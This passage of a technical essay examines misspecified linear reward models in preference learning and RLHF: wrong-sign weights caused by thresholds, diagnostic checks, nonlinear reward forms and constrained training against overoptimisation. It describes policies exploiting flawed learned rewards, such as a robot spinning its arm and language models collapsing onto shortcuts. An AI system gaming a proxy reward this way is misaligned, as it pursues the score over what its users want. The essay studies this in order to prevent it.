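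Checking every weight after each split, not just the weight of the feature used to split the data, can reveal a wrong sign. In the driving example, suppose smoothness varies among drivers with the same gap, with a variance of 1/36. The weight on smoothness fitted to all drivers is −0.17. Refitting only to drivers with gaps of 0 and 1 second gives +0.5, the true value, and so does refitting only to those with gaps of 1 and 2 seconds. The error disappears because each part has only two gap values, so a linear model can fit the gap's effect exactly.

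A milder version keeps all the data but counts some outcomes more than others. If the true reward is linear in the features, this changes the fitted weights only by chance, as long as the researcher decides how much each outcome counts from its features and not from the answers people gave. In the dose example, counting each overdose half as much changes the weight from −1.79 to −0.98, and counting it a tenth as much changes it to +0.40. A weight that changes this much depends on the mix of doses in the data as well as on the drug's effect.

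Refits are less precise because they use less data or count it unevenly, so the signs may differ by chance. Refitting to many random resamples shows how much the weights move by chance. A large movement in weights fitted to comparisons doesn't prove that the reward is nonlinear, because uneven attention can also cause it, as in the three-item example. Stable weights can still have the wrong signs. For example, the line fits the three original drivers exactly, so counting some of them more than others doesn't change the weight of −0.5 on smooth braking.

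### Changing one feature and asking again

When existing data can't determine the sign of a feature's weight, the most direct check is to ask people to choose between two outcomes that differ only in that feature. To test smooth braking, both drivers could keep a two-second gap while only one brakes smoothly. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they prefer the smooth driver 62% of the time. The majority of 100 answers would then favour that driver about 99% of the time, and the fitted weight of −0.5 would clearly have the wrong sign.

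One such comparison tests the direction at only one value of the feature, so the comparisons have to cover low, middle and high values, as well as values that the policy could reach but the original data did not include.

Some features are hard to change without changing others. For example, a longer answer usually contains more information, which is why Fein and colleagues' verbose versions of correct mathematics answers were useful. Developers can also edit outcomes and check how the reward changes without asking people for judgments, as in the tests of medical rubrics, but they must already know which edits should improve the outcome.

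### Watching the trained policy

As in the mini-golf study, a trained policy's behaviour can show errors that test questions miss. The feeding robot's error was obvious from its behaviour. To rule out a failure of policy training, Tien and colleagues checked that the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. A developer without a true reward can make a similar check by comparing the learned reward's scores for the policy and for behaviour that people already consider good.

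This check shows that a reward is wrong, but not why. To find the cause, Tien and colleagues plotted how the learned reward changed as each input increased, which is equivalent to reading the weights of a linear model. For the reaching robot, the plots showed that the reward changed in the wrong direction with one component of the distance to the target, and that fast joint movement earned a small reward. Fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and the robot had learned to spin its arm.

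A policy may also look fine because it never reaches the values where the sign is wrong. If the available doses stop at 8 units, a positive weight gives the right dose, and the error appears only when someone allows larger doses. Developers should test the policy in simulation first, since the behaviour that exposes the error may be dangerous.

### Noticing the problem during learning

A robot can also look for misspecification while people are still teaching it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, made a robot estimate how well its best available reward explains what a person does. For demonstrations, the method assumes

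P(x) ∝ exp(−β · (θ₁Φ₁(x) + … + θₙΦₙ(x)))

where x is the demonstrated movement, Φ₁ to Φₙ are its features added up over time, and θ₁ to θₙ are weights on costs. The weights have a fixed overall length, so β alone measures how closely the person's behaviour follows them. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. This one estimates it together with the weights, and if β is low for every possible set of weights, no available reward explains the person well.

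Twelve people showed a robot arm how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the method found the right weights with a high β. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance that wasn't among the features, β was low for all weights.

When a person physically corrects a robot, the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else, so the robot adjusts its weights less. In a test with 12 people, this reduced errors when the corrections concerned an unknown feature and made no significant difference when they concerned a known one.

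The method can miss an unknown feature that is correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

The method should work better for the drug. In a linear model with one feature, the size of the weight plays the role of β. Error-free comparisons of doses from 0 to 10 give a weight of only 0.013, as if people were choosing almost at random. Asking the same questions twice would show that they aren't, because their answers would match. Consistent answers and a weight near zero suggest that the model has the wrong form.

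*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding features that people neglected while teaching. If a person cares about keeping a cup upright and attends to it, the cup's angle should be similar in all their demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy with the cup. The method compares each feature's variance in the demonstrations with its variance in simulations where a policy does or does not pursue that feature. It then lists the doubtful features and requests new demonstrations.

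In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after the robot named the neglected feature slightly improved the learned reward, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Unguided demonstrations worsened it by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot worsened it by 0.016. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study tested the explanations but not the detection. In simulations that tested both together, the method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features did.

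In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and chooses comparisons to relearn those. After five questions in simulation, the reward was on average 13% better than with standard question selection. But if the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information.

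Both methods look for features that people did not attend to when teaching, and they can give misleading results when a preference has a threshold. If a doctor gives every patient about 8 units, the dose varies very little, so it would count as well taught even though no single weight can express the preference. Drivers who don't care about extra distance beyond one second would keep widely varying gaps, and the method might keep asking about the gap even though they had already handled it as they wanted. The targeted comparisons could still expose a change of direction if somebody looked at the answers separately for low and high values, but the method combines them into one weight.

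### Other causes of a wrong sign

Some surprising signs are correct. Kennedy describes a regression in which a family room lowers the price of a house. The model also includes floor area, so the weight describes adding a family room without making the house larger, which leaves less space for other rooms. Similarly, a negative weight on an answer's length may be correct if the model also counts the useful facts in the answer, because extra words that add no useful facts are padding.

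Omitted features are a common cause of signs that really are wrong. In another of Kennedy's examples, women who smoked were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later, because the smokers in the sample were mostly younger. Adding age to the model solved the problem. With a threshold, the feature is already in the model, but its effect is modeled with the wrong shape.

Chance can reverse a sign when there are few data or when two features nearly always move together. For example, the prices of coffee and tea tend to rise and fall together, so a regression may suggest that people buy more coffee when it gets more expensive. More data will eventually fix this kind of error, but not one caused by a threshold. A few unusual observations can also reverse a sign. In data on American states, infant mortality seemed to rise with the number of doctors until researchers removed the District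 of Columbia, which has many doctors and also extreme poverty.

Reward models can also err because they rest on assumptions about how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. For example, a shopper might buy expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

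In their simulations, the average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the robot both assumed that the person had a better option than any they really had and overlooked some of their real options. With only one of these mistakes, it was 0.23 or less. With both mistakes, the person's choice could be the worst on the robot's list, which pushed the robot's beliefs towards the opposite of the truth. Similarly, if a clinic stocks no more than 3 units of a drug but a reward model assumes that doctors could have given 8, their choice of 3 looks like evidence that less is better.

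How much such mistakes matter depends on their kind. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in the learned reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice. The paper also proves a bound under a smoothness condition. The condition requires roughly that if moving a reward weight in one direction makes an action less attractive, moving it further in that direction never makes the action more attractive. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most a constant times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

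Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that none of the three standard models of behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor (how much a person values later rewards relative to earlier ones) or to a wrong description of how actions change the world. The model that assumes people choose perfectly is the least robust of the three. The model that assumes they make random errors, with worse errors less likely, is robust to at least moderate mistakes of other kinds.

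A reward model can also confuse means with ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a process with three states. An ordinary state has a reward of 0, an unpleasant intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the goal has a large positive reward. People can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and they then return to the ordinary state for a long time.

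If people compare single steps, they may prefer the step into the intermediate state because of what comes next. The standard Bradley–Terry fit assumes they judge only the rewards within the step. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward then equals each state's long-term value, up to a constant. The intermediate state therefore gets a higher score than the ordinary one, although its true reward is lower. When the goal's reward is large enough, the trained policy stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 at every step. The learned reward in their proof has a separate score for every state, so the error doesn't depend on a threshold or a missing feature.

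Controlled questions can help separate these causes. If the wrong sign comes from options people imagine, showing them both options removes the error. If people are confusing means with ends, telling them that neither option has further consequences should change their answers. If the cause is a threshold, their answers change direction or level off as the feature increases, even when they can see both options and neither has further consequences.

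### Changing a model until its signs look right

Kennedy warns that trying other models until a wrong sign goes away tends to produce a model that fits the peculiarities of one data set. The same data can't then be used to test the model impartially, because they were used to choose it. Kennedy approves of looking for a new explanation after a surprising result, as long as researchers test the explanation on other data and report how much the results depend on their choices.

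Thresholds make this danger especially clear because a designer can move them. Kennedy cites a study of whether bad weather lowers share prices. The sign was positive when "bad weather" meant complete cloud cover and humidity above 70%. It reversed when the definition changed to cloud cover above 80% or humidity outside 25–75%.

In the driving example, smooth braking gets a positive weight if the designer leaves out the gap, takes its square root or replaces it with the yes/no feature. The last two models fit all three drivers exactly, so the designer can't use the signs or the fit to choose between them. The designer can instead test the models on a new driver with a two-second gap and ordinary braking, whose true reward is 1. The model without the gap gives this driver a score of 0.5, the square-root model gives 1.41 and the yes/no model gives 1.

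## What can replace the linear term?

Designers can keep the weighted sum and give it better features, replace each weight with a curve, or fit a model whose shape is not fixed in advance. If the threshold is in one known feature, an extra feature or a single curve is often enough. More flexible models usually need more answers. All of these models can go wrong where the data are missing, so the choice of comparisons matters as much as the choice of model.

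### Adding features by hand

The simplest repair is to add functions of the measurement to the weighted sum. A *step* equals 1 above a cut-off c and 0 below it, so the reward can jump at c. A *hinge*, max(0, x − c), lets the slope change at c. A square, x², lets the reward bend smoothly. Roboticists often build in a nonlinear shape from the start. For example, *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) caps a robot arm's distance from a laptop at a fixed value, so moving further away adds nothing to the reward.

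The table shows what each addition does in the drug example, fitted by least squares to scores for doses from 0 to 10.

| Added to the dose | Weight on dose | Highest-scoring dose | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | +6.66 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Hinge at 8 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Step at 8 | +0.98 | 8 | 8 |
| Step and hinge at 8 | +1.00 | 8 | 8 |

Using both the step and the hinge gives an exact fit, with weights of −28 and −1 respectively. Crossing the limit lowers the score by 28 points, and further units don't change it. The hinge alone fails, even with the right cut-off, because it can't produce a jump. The fitted line is therefore flatter below 8, which brings it closer to the overdoses just above the limit. A hinge suits an effect that levels off, such as that of the gap between cars. A squared term produces a peak, but in the wrong place.

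A step at the wrong cut-off can be worse than no step. Suppose the model's features are the dose and a step at a guessed cut-off. If the guess is 7 units, the weight on dose is barely positive (+0.04) and the model recommends 7 units, which leaves the patient only one point worse off than the best dose would. If the guess is 9, the weight is −0.88 and the model recommends no drug. If the guess is 8.3, the weight is +0.29, which looks reasonable, but the model recommends 8.3 units, an overdose.

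Designers can try many cut-offs and keep the one with the smallest error. But if the data have no doses between 7.5 and 8.5, every cut-off in that range fits equally well when the model has both a step and a hinge, so a cautious designer would use 7.5. If the data have no doses above 8, the step and the hinge are zero for every outcome, and their weights can't be estimated. Fitting methods that keep weights small then set both weights to zero, and the model recommends 10 units.

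Comparisons can also recover the three weights if people answer as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The answers give little information about the size of the step, but knowing that the step is large is enough to choose a dose.

Adding features requires fairly little extra data. In Shi and Knox's method, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so adding two features to a list of ten takes about a fifth more questions. They achieve this by inventing pairs of outcomes whose features differ in exactly the direction they want to test. That isn't always possible here. The dose and the step come from the same measurement, so no outcome combines a dose of 4 with "above 8". Their guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply.

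### One curve per feature

An additive model does not need a cut-off in advance. It replaces each weight with a fitted curve:

r(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each curve can take any of the four shapes, and designers can plot and read it. The curves can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature, such as two criteria that count only together. Cousins and colleagues state the underlying assumption as an axiom that the effect of changing two features must follow from the effects of changing each one alone. Designers can test this assumption by asking about the two changes separately and then together.

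Replacing the line with a curve means estimating more numbers. A curve made of ten flat pieces, for example, has nine differences to estimate instead of one slope. In the kidney studies, unconstrained smooth curves predicted people's choices less well than straight lines did, while curves that could only rise or only fall predicted them at least as well as straight lines.

Such a *monotonic constraint* is useful when designers know the direction of an effect but not its shape. People never mind a longer gap between cars, so a curve that can't fall will rise until the gap reaches one second and then stay level. Without the constraint, a few odd answers about long gaps could make the curve dip.

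A sign constraint alone helps less. If the three-driver model stays linear in the gap but can't give smooth braking a negative weight, least squares sets that weight to zero instead of −0.5. This removes the wrong sign, but the policy still gets no reward for braking smoothly.

The constraint forces an error when the true curve has a peak or a sudden drop. For doses from 0 to 10, the best-fitting curve that never falls is flat at −0.8. The overdoses lower the curve at high doses, and because it can never fall, it must be at least as low at every smaller dose. The best-fitting curve that never rises is more useful. It is 4 for every dose up to 8 and −20 above that, so it drops exactly at the limit but scores no drug and the best dose equally. Neither curve matches the drug's actual effect, and collecting more scores over the same range would not change them.

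A curve can also be right on average across questions but wrong for each one. Fein and colleagues point out that corrections for length bias usually target a pattern pooled over all questions, so they may not work when a system chooses among several answers to the same question. The useful length of an answer presumably depends on the question.

### Curves that depend on context

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let the curve for a feature change with the situation. Distance from a stove, for example, matters when the stove is hot and is irrelevant when it is off. Their reward is

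r(s) = θ₁·φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + θₙ·φ′ₙ(φₙ(s), s)

where s is the full state of the scene, φᵢ is a raw feature such as distance from the stove, and φ′ᵢ is a *calibrated feature*, a small neural network that turns the raw value into a number between 0 and 1. The θs are ordinary weights. The form allows thresholds, including thresholds in the context, and nothing in it rules out a peak.

A calibrated feature is trained by showing a person two states and asking in which one the robot better respects that feature alone. The person can also answer that the two are equivalent, which lets the network learn that a curve is flat. Ordinary comparisons of whole outcomes then determine the weights.

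They tested this on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Their method used 100 questions for each context-dependent feature, and the rival methods used the same total number of ordinary comparisons. All the methods then learned ten new rewards. When one feature depended on context, the calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15% after 5 to 10 further comparisons, and the paper reports that the method needed a tenth as many of these comparisons to match the rivals. The lead was smaller when all three features depended on context. The method was helped by the simulated people having rewards of exactly the form it assumes.

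The 12 participants in one study thought the calibrated features matched their preferences better than the raw distances did. The ratings levelled off after about 50 questions per feature. Only about half the participants had the same general preference, so a curve learned from one person may not suit another.

The method failed at some thresholds. In the simulation, the distance from the stove should stop mattering when the stove is off, but the learned feature often failed to capture this. The stove's heat was drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the stove was exactly off in almost no training states. The problem didn't appear in the study with people, which used a few fixed heat settings. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say the method has the same weakness wherever a feature changes only within a small part of its range, because randomly chosen pairs rarely fall in that part.

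### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes fewer assumptions about shape. It starts from a probability distribution over reward functions in which similar outcomes probably have similar rewards. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use, the similarity of outcomes a and b is essentially

k(a, b) = exp(−θ·‖a − b‖²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their features and θ determines how quickly the similarity fades. They also fix the reward of one reference outcome at zero, since comparisons can't reveal the overall level. If θ is 0.5 and dose is the only feature, the similarity is 0.61 for doses one unit apart, 0.14 for two units and almost zero for four.

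They assume that people choose A over B with probability

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2·σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy the answers are. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer makes some reward functions more probable and others less. The exact result is hard to compute, so they approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable function. The model then has an average prediction and a variance for every outcome.

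The main advantage of a Gaussian process over a linear term is that it gives a variance with each prediction. If all the comparisons are between doses from 0 to 8 units, a linear model scores a dose of 10 units higher than one of 8, with no measure of uncertainty. Beyond 8 units, the Gaussian process's average prediction moves back towards its starting value and its variance grows, so a developer can see that the prediction for 10 units is uncertain.

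The variance also helps to choose questions. The expected information from a question is

H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the model can't predict the answer. The second is small when the person would answer confidently if the reward were known. Suppose the model gives even odds both for 4 units against 4.1 and for 8 units against 10. In the first pair the rewards are nearly equal, so the answer will be close to a coin toss and teaches almost nothing. In the second pair the model simply doesn't know, and the answer could be worth nearly one bit, the most that a yes/no answer can provide.

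Learning a replacement can take a lot of data. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) simulated 30 users of an assistive robot whose rewards depended on eight outcomes. Reaching 90% accuracy on a test set with many pairs of similar reward took 958 random questions, 563 questions chosen to be informative, or 413 chosen by the paper's own method, which also considers what each trial would teach about the robot's effects on the user. At two minutes per question, 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours. For pairs that differed more clearly in reward, about 50 questions were enough.

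A linear reward never reached 90% in the simulation, while the Gaussian process kept improving. The comparison favours the Gaussian process because the simulated rewards came from one. However, the Gaussian process had an error of only 6 to 8% after 1,000 questions when tested with three other kinds of simulated user.

Choosing the questions that would give the most information stopped helping as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested, it took more questions than choosing at random. Park and Collins think this method selected questions from regions with little data, where the possible reward functions disagree only because they extrapolate differently. They also found that leaving out an outcome people cared about did far more harm than including an irrelevant one, so making the reward function's shape flexible doesn't make up for a missing feature.

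The model still has trouble with sudden drops because its similarity formula assumes a smooth reward. Between a dose known to be safe and a dose known to be harmful, it predicts a gradual decline. If those two doses are far apart, the highest-scoring dose can lie above the limit. The model also needs a lot of computation when there are many comparisons or many features, and Bıyık and colleagues assume that the number of features is small.

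### Neural reward models

A large enough neural network can approximate any of these shapes, including effects that depend on several features at once. *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), a simulation published with the econirl software package for estimating rewards from behaviour, shows the benefit. The true reward includes the product of two features, but the fitted models receive only the separate features. Most linear rewards gave choice probabilities about 0.10 from the true ones, while most neural rewards came within about 0.02. The designers deliberately made the product's effect larger than the effects of the separate features, and all the data came from one small environment.

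Networks are less reliable outside the range of their data. A network built from the common ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its output eventually follows a straight line past the highest dose in the data. If it were trained on doses from 0 to 8, it would probably learn that more is better and recommend 10 units, as the linear model does.

Robotics has a similar problem on a larger scale. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models ranked 72 to 77% of pairs as people did. On tool use the figure was 52 to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. In one video a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and the predicted reward stays high. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training data that consist mostly of successes. With so few examples of failure, the models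 have little evidence of where progress stops being good.

A network can also learn the wrong feature. The feeding robot that moved the spoon past the patient's mouth had a neural reward model. Fein and colleagues found another case in language models when they added a short expression of doubt to answers. A reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one, but all five models preferred the confident one. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged. Whether hedging should raise or lower the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. A network can represent that dependence, but these five models hadn't learned it.

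Theory suggests one reason this is difficult. Higuchi and colleagues study a reward that depends on a single weighted combination of many inputs. In their analysis, the network has to find that combination before it can fit the shape of the reward. If training concentrates too early on the highest-scoring examples, a few misleading ones can dominate. Their rewards are smooth polynomials, so the results don't cover a step function.

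Researchers have begun to develop uncertainty estimates for neural reward models like those that make it easy to choose questions for a linear model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a network on some initial comparisons, finds the few directions in which its parameters moved most, and tracks uncertainty only along those. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates a language reward model's uncertainty about each comparison. The method can then query either the most uncertain pairs or the strongest candidate answers. Querying the strongest candidates refines the top of the ranking but may never explore the region where a threshold lies.

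### Readable weights or the right shape?

The usual argument for linear rewards is that people can read them. Shi and Knox add that some techniques require linear rewards to reuse earlier training when the weights change. A network with thousands of parameters offers neither benefit.

But a weight is useful to a reader only if it describes the effect correctly, and a clear number like the drug's −1.79 makes a wrong conclusion more convincing. When a single feature has a threshold, there is little need to trade accuracy for readability, because a plotted curve is nearly as easy to read as a weight and shows where the effect changes. The tradeoff is harder to avoid when features interact, because a separate curve for each feature can't describe their effects correctly.

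Some methods use a network to find the features but still combine them using readable weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns features from many people's comparisons and gives each person their own weights, without requiring anyone to explain their criteria. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a language model's internal activity into many features and describes each in words. One feature, described as guidance and support, has a positive weight. This is easy to interpret, but more encouragement still always raises the score, and users may well want it only up to a point.

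The econirl simulation shows that making a model readable can lose much of what it has learned. One method, GLADIUS, trained a network that predicted choices well, with probabilities 0.04 from the true ones. It then converted what the network had learned into weights on the two original features. A policy based on those weights lost at least as much reward as policies based on most of the ordinary linear fits.

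### Asking on both sides of a threshold

A better form can't make up for data that don't determine the answer. The table shows the least-squares weight on smooth braking in the driving example, first with the original three drivers and then with a fourth added who keeps a two-second gap but brakes in the ordinary way. The true weight is +0.50.

| Form of the gap's effect | Three drivers | Four drivers |
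|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.50 | +0.33 |
| Free curve | Undetermined | +0.50 |

Adding one new driver to the data corrects the sign even if the model's form is still wrong. A free curve alone doesn't correct it, because with three drivers a change in the curve can offset a change in the weight and leave the fit the same. Designers should therefore collect examples of rare feature combinations, especially when two features normally rise together. To find out whether two criteria matter only when both are met, they need outcomes that meet both, only the first, only the second, and neither.

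A few chosen comparisons can locate a suspected threshold better than a large random sample. Suppose a designer knows that 4 units of the drug are safe and 10 are harmful. The designer asks people to compare 4 units with the midpoint, 7, and they prefer 7, so the limit is higher. They then prefer 4 to the next midpoint, 8.5, so the limit is lower than 8.5. After six such questions, the limit must lie between about 7.94 and 8.03 if every answer is right. Comparing each dose with 4, rather than with the last safe dose, keeps the answers reliable. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, they prefer 7.94 units to 4 about 98% of the time, but to 7.75 only about 55% of the time. The search assumes that there is a single limit and that reward rises with dose below it.

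Telling people which feature a question is about also helps. In a study by Merker and colleagues, 12 people answered ten questions per task, and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. In their simulations, though, continuing with such questions sometimes made the reward worse, because the answers didn't show how the feature trades off against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Questions about a single feature are good for finding the shape of its effect on the reward, but people still need to compare whole outcomes to show how important it is.

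It is often unsafe to demonstrate the harmful side of a threshold. Shi and Knox use invented outcomes, much like "would you rather" questions, so a designer can ask about an overdose without causing one. Similarly, Merker and colleagues showed their robot's movements in simulation because a real robot would have needed a safety filter, and people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour.

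## How can training be limited when the form of the reward is in doubt?

Developers who can't tell whether a linear reward has the right form can still limit how hard they train on it. The usual limit, a KL penalty, keeps the policy close to its starting point but doesn't correct a weight that points in the wrong direction. Other methods can avoid the resulting harm, but they need trusted measurements of quality or a good list of alternative rewards. All of these methods can give up some reward if the linear model was right.

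### What a KL penalty does not fix

Training a policy with a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's original probability by exp(λ·r̂), where λ is smaller when the penalty is stronger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such a policy can't produce an outcome that the reference policy never produces. If the reference policy never gives more than 8 units of the drug, no amount of this training on a positive weight leads to an overdose.

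The penalty gives less protection when the harmful behaviour is already common. Suppose a reference policy always keeps a two-second gap and brakes smoothly half the time. With the weight of −0.5 from the three drivers, the trained policy brakes smoothly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.5λ))

This is 49% at λ = 0.1, 38% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 4. A stronger penalty slows the move away from smooth braking, but no penalty reverses it.

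The penalty for giving up smooth braking altogether is also small. The KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.7, compared with log 100, or about 4.6, for always choosing an outcome that initially had a 1% probability. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this weakness in language models, which can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy also uses them.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of a spurious feature and what people really accept. In the formula for the trained policy, the penalty scales both parts by the same factor, so a stronger penalty weakens the useful part as much as the spurious one.

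### Training up to a level and no further

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, replaced fixed weights with target levels. They started from rewards that add up several component scores, each of which is useful only up to a point. They call the value beyond which a higher component score goes with lower true quality its *proxy point*. Their most successful method brings each component to its proxy point and holds it there, while staying as close as possible to the reference policy:

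maximise −KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to vᵢ(π) = θᵢ for every component i

Here vᵢ(π) is the average score of component i under the policy π, and θᵢ is its proxy point. To solve this, they give each constraint a number ξᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and look for

max over π, min over ξ of −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σᵢ ξᵢ · (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

Training updates the policy and the multipliers together. While a component is below its level, its multiplier rises and the policy is rewarded more for increasing it. When the component is above its level, the multiplier falls and can become negative, in which case the policy is rewarded for reducing the component.

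For fixed multipliers ξᵢ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(Σ ξᵢrᵢ(x)), where rᵢ(x) is the score of outcome x on component i. The multipliers therefore act as weights, but the target levels determine their signs. Suppose the policy already keeps the right gap and smooth braking is a separate component. Setting the target for smooth braking above its current average gives it a positive multiplier, whatever weight the three drivers produced. If the whole fitted reward is a single component, it still contains the wrong weight. The method then produces the same policies as a KL penalty, and the target level only determines how far the policy moves from π_ref.

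### Finding the level

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the task of continuing everyday conversations. One component of the reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They trained the model on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked true quality. In both cases it rose and then fell.

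The two components were correlated, so the best level for one depended on the other. The researchers fitted a surface to true quality as a function of both scores and used the scores at its highest point as the levels. These levels worked better than levels found for each component separately, and setting them 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

This search took ten training runs. Another version used less compute by adjusting the levels during a single run twice as long. It used the Nelder–Mead method, which moves a small set of trial points towards better results. This version performed well, but it sometimes settled on a local optimum, and the range of workable levels was small enough that the starting points may already have included a good one.

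The earlier drug example, in which the reference policy gives an overdose to one patient in a hundred, shows why the level has to come from testing policies. The component is the dose, and the policy stays as close to the reference as its target average dose allows.

| Target for the average dose | Chance of an overdose | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (10% too low) | 3% | 5.48 |
| 7.2 (proxy point) | 5% | 5.69 |
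| 7.9 (10% too high) | 10% | 5.06 |
| 8.0 (best single dose) | 11% | 4.79 |

A designer who set the target at the best dose, 8 units, would do worse than one who set it 10% too low, because the constraint applies to the average dose. Some patients can get 10 units as long as others get less.

### The need for a trusted measure

Nobody can find a proxy point from the fitted reward alone, because that reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Wahi similarly notes that, when deciding when to stop training, a plateau in the learned reward is not a plateau in true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least some access to the true objective. In their experiments, they used an average of other text-quality metrics instead of human ratings, which would have been expensive.

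A team that can collect some trusted judgements could also use them to repair the reward before training starts, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to do this. Repairing a linear reward would have limited benefit unless the repair also added the missing threshold.

The standard guarantee for this kind of training covers the average of all the policies it passes through, but developers normally deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for a related problem, in which secondary objectives must reach minimum levels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that starts only when the expected cost exceeds its threshold. This penalty works like a hinge, but it applies to the expected cost instead of the cost of each answer.

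### A later test with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, adapted the method to a single learned reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, and three smaller ones learned to imitate it. They looked for the proxy point in several training runs and used the most cautious value. They also clipped the multiplier, because the original smooth limit made it respond too slowly in their shorter runs.

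The learned reward stayed near its target as intended, but the true reward kept changing. Training was unstable, and the length of the answers varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the learned reward alone may not show when over-optimisation begins. We would expect this if policies with the same average learned reward can differ in quality, as they do in the drug example.

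Their own method instead discourages answers containing words that would have been very unlikely in the reward model's training data. The learned rewards ranked pairs of answers correctly 72 to 76% of the time when the answers stayed within that data, and only 58 to 62% when they didn't. The method reached the highest true reward in their tests, and it kept working further from the starting policy than a KL penalty did. These comparisons come from the method's own developers, who also note that it assumes a well-trained reward model. The method wouldn't correct the weight on smooth braking, which is wrong even though the reward model fits its data perfectly.

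### Testing for linearity first

An algorithm can also check whether rewards are linear before relying on that assumption. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) studies this in a *bandit* problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of N options and sees a noisy reward for its choice. The algorithm's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

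If rewards are linear in d features, a method called OFUL has regret of about d√T after T choices, ignoring constants and logarithms. UCB, which learns about each of the N options separately, has regret of about √(NT), so OFUL has the better guarantee when N is greater than d². But if the rewards are far from linear, OFUL's regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case its average regret per choice doesn't approach zero.

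Their algorithm first samples d + 1 options, k times each. It fits a linear model to the first d and uses it to predict a range for the reward of the last one. It then compares this prediction with the range estimated from that option's own samples. If the two ranges overlap, it uses OFUL from then on, and otherwise it uses UCB. (The published pseudocode has these two cases the wrong way round, contrary to the paper's own analysis.)

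With enough samples, the algorithm's regret is about d√T when the rewards are linear. It is about √(NT) when predicting one option's reward linearly from those of d others is nearly always wrong by at least some fixed amount. Small deviations from linearity don't matter much, since OFUL tolerates them.

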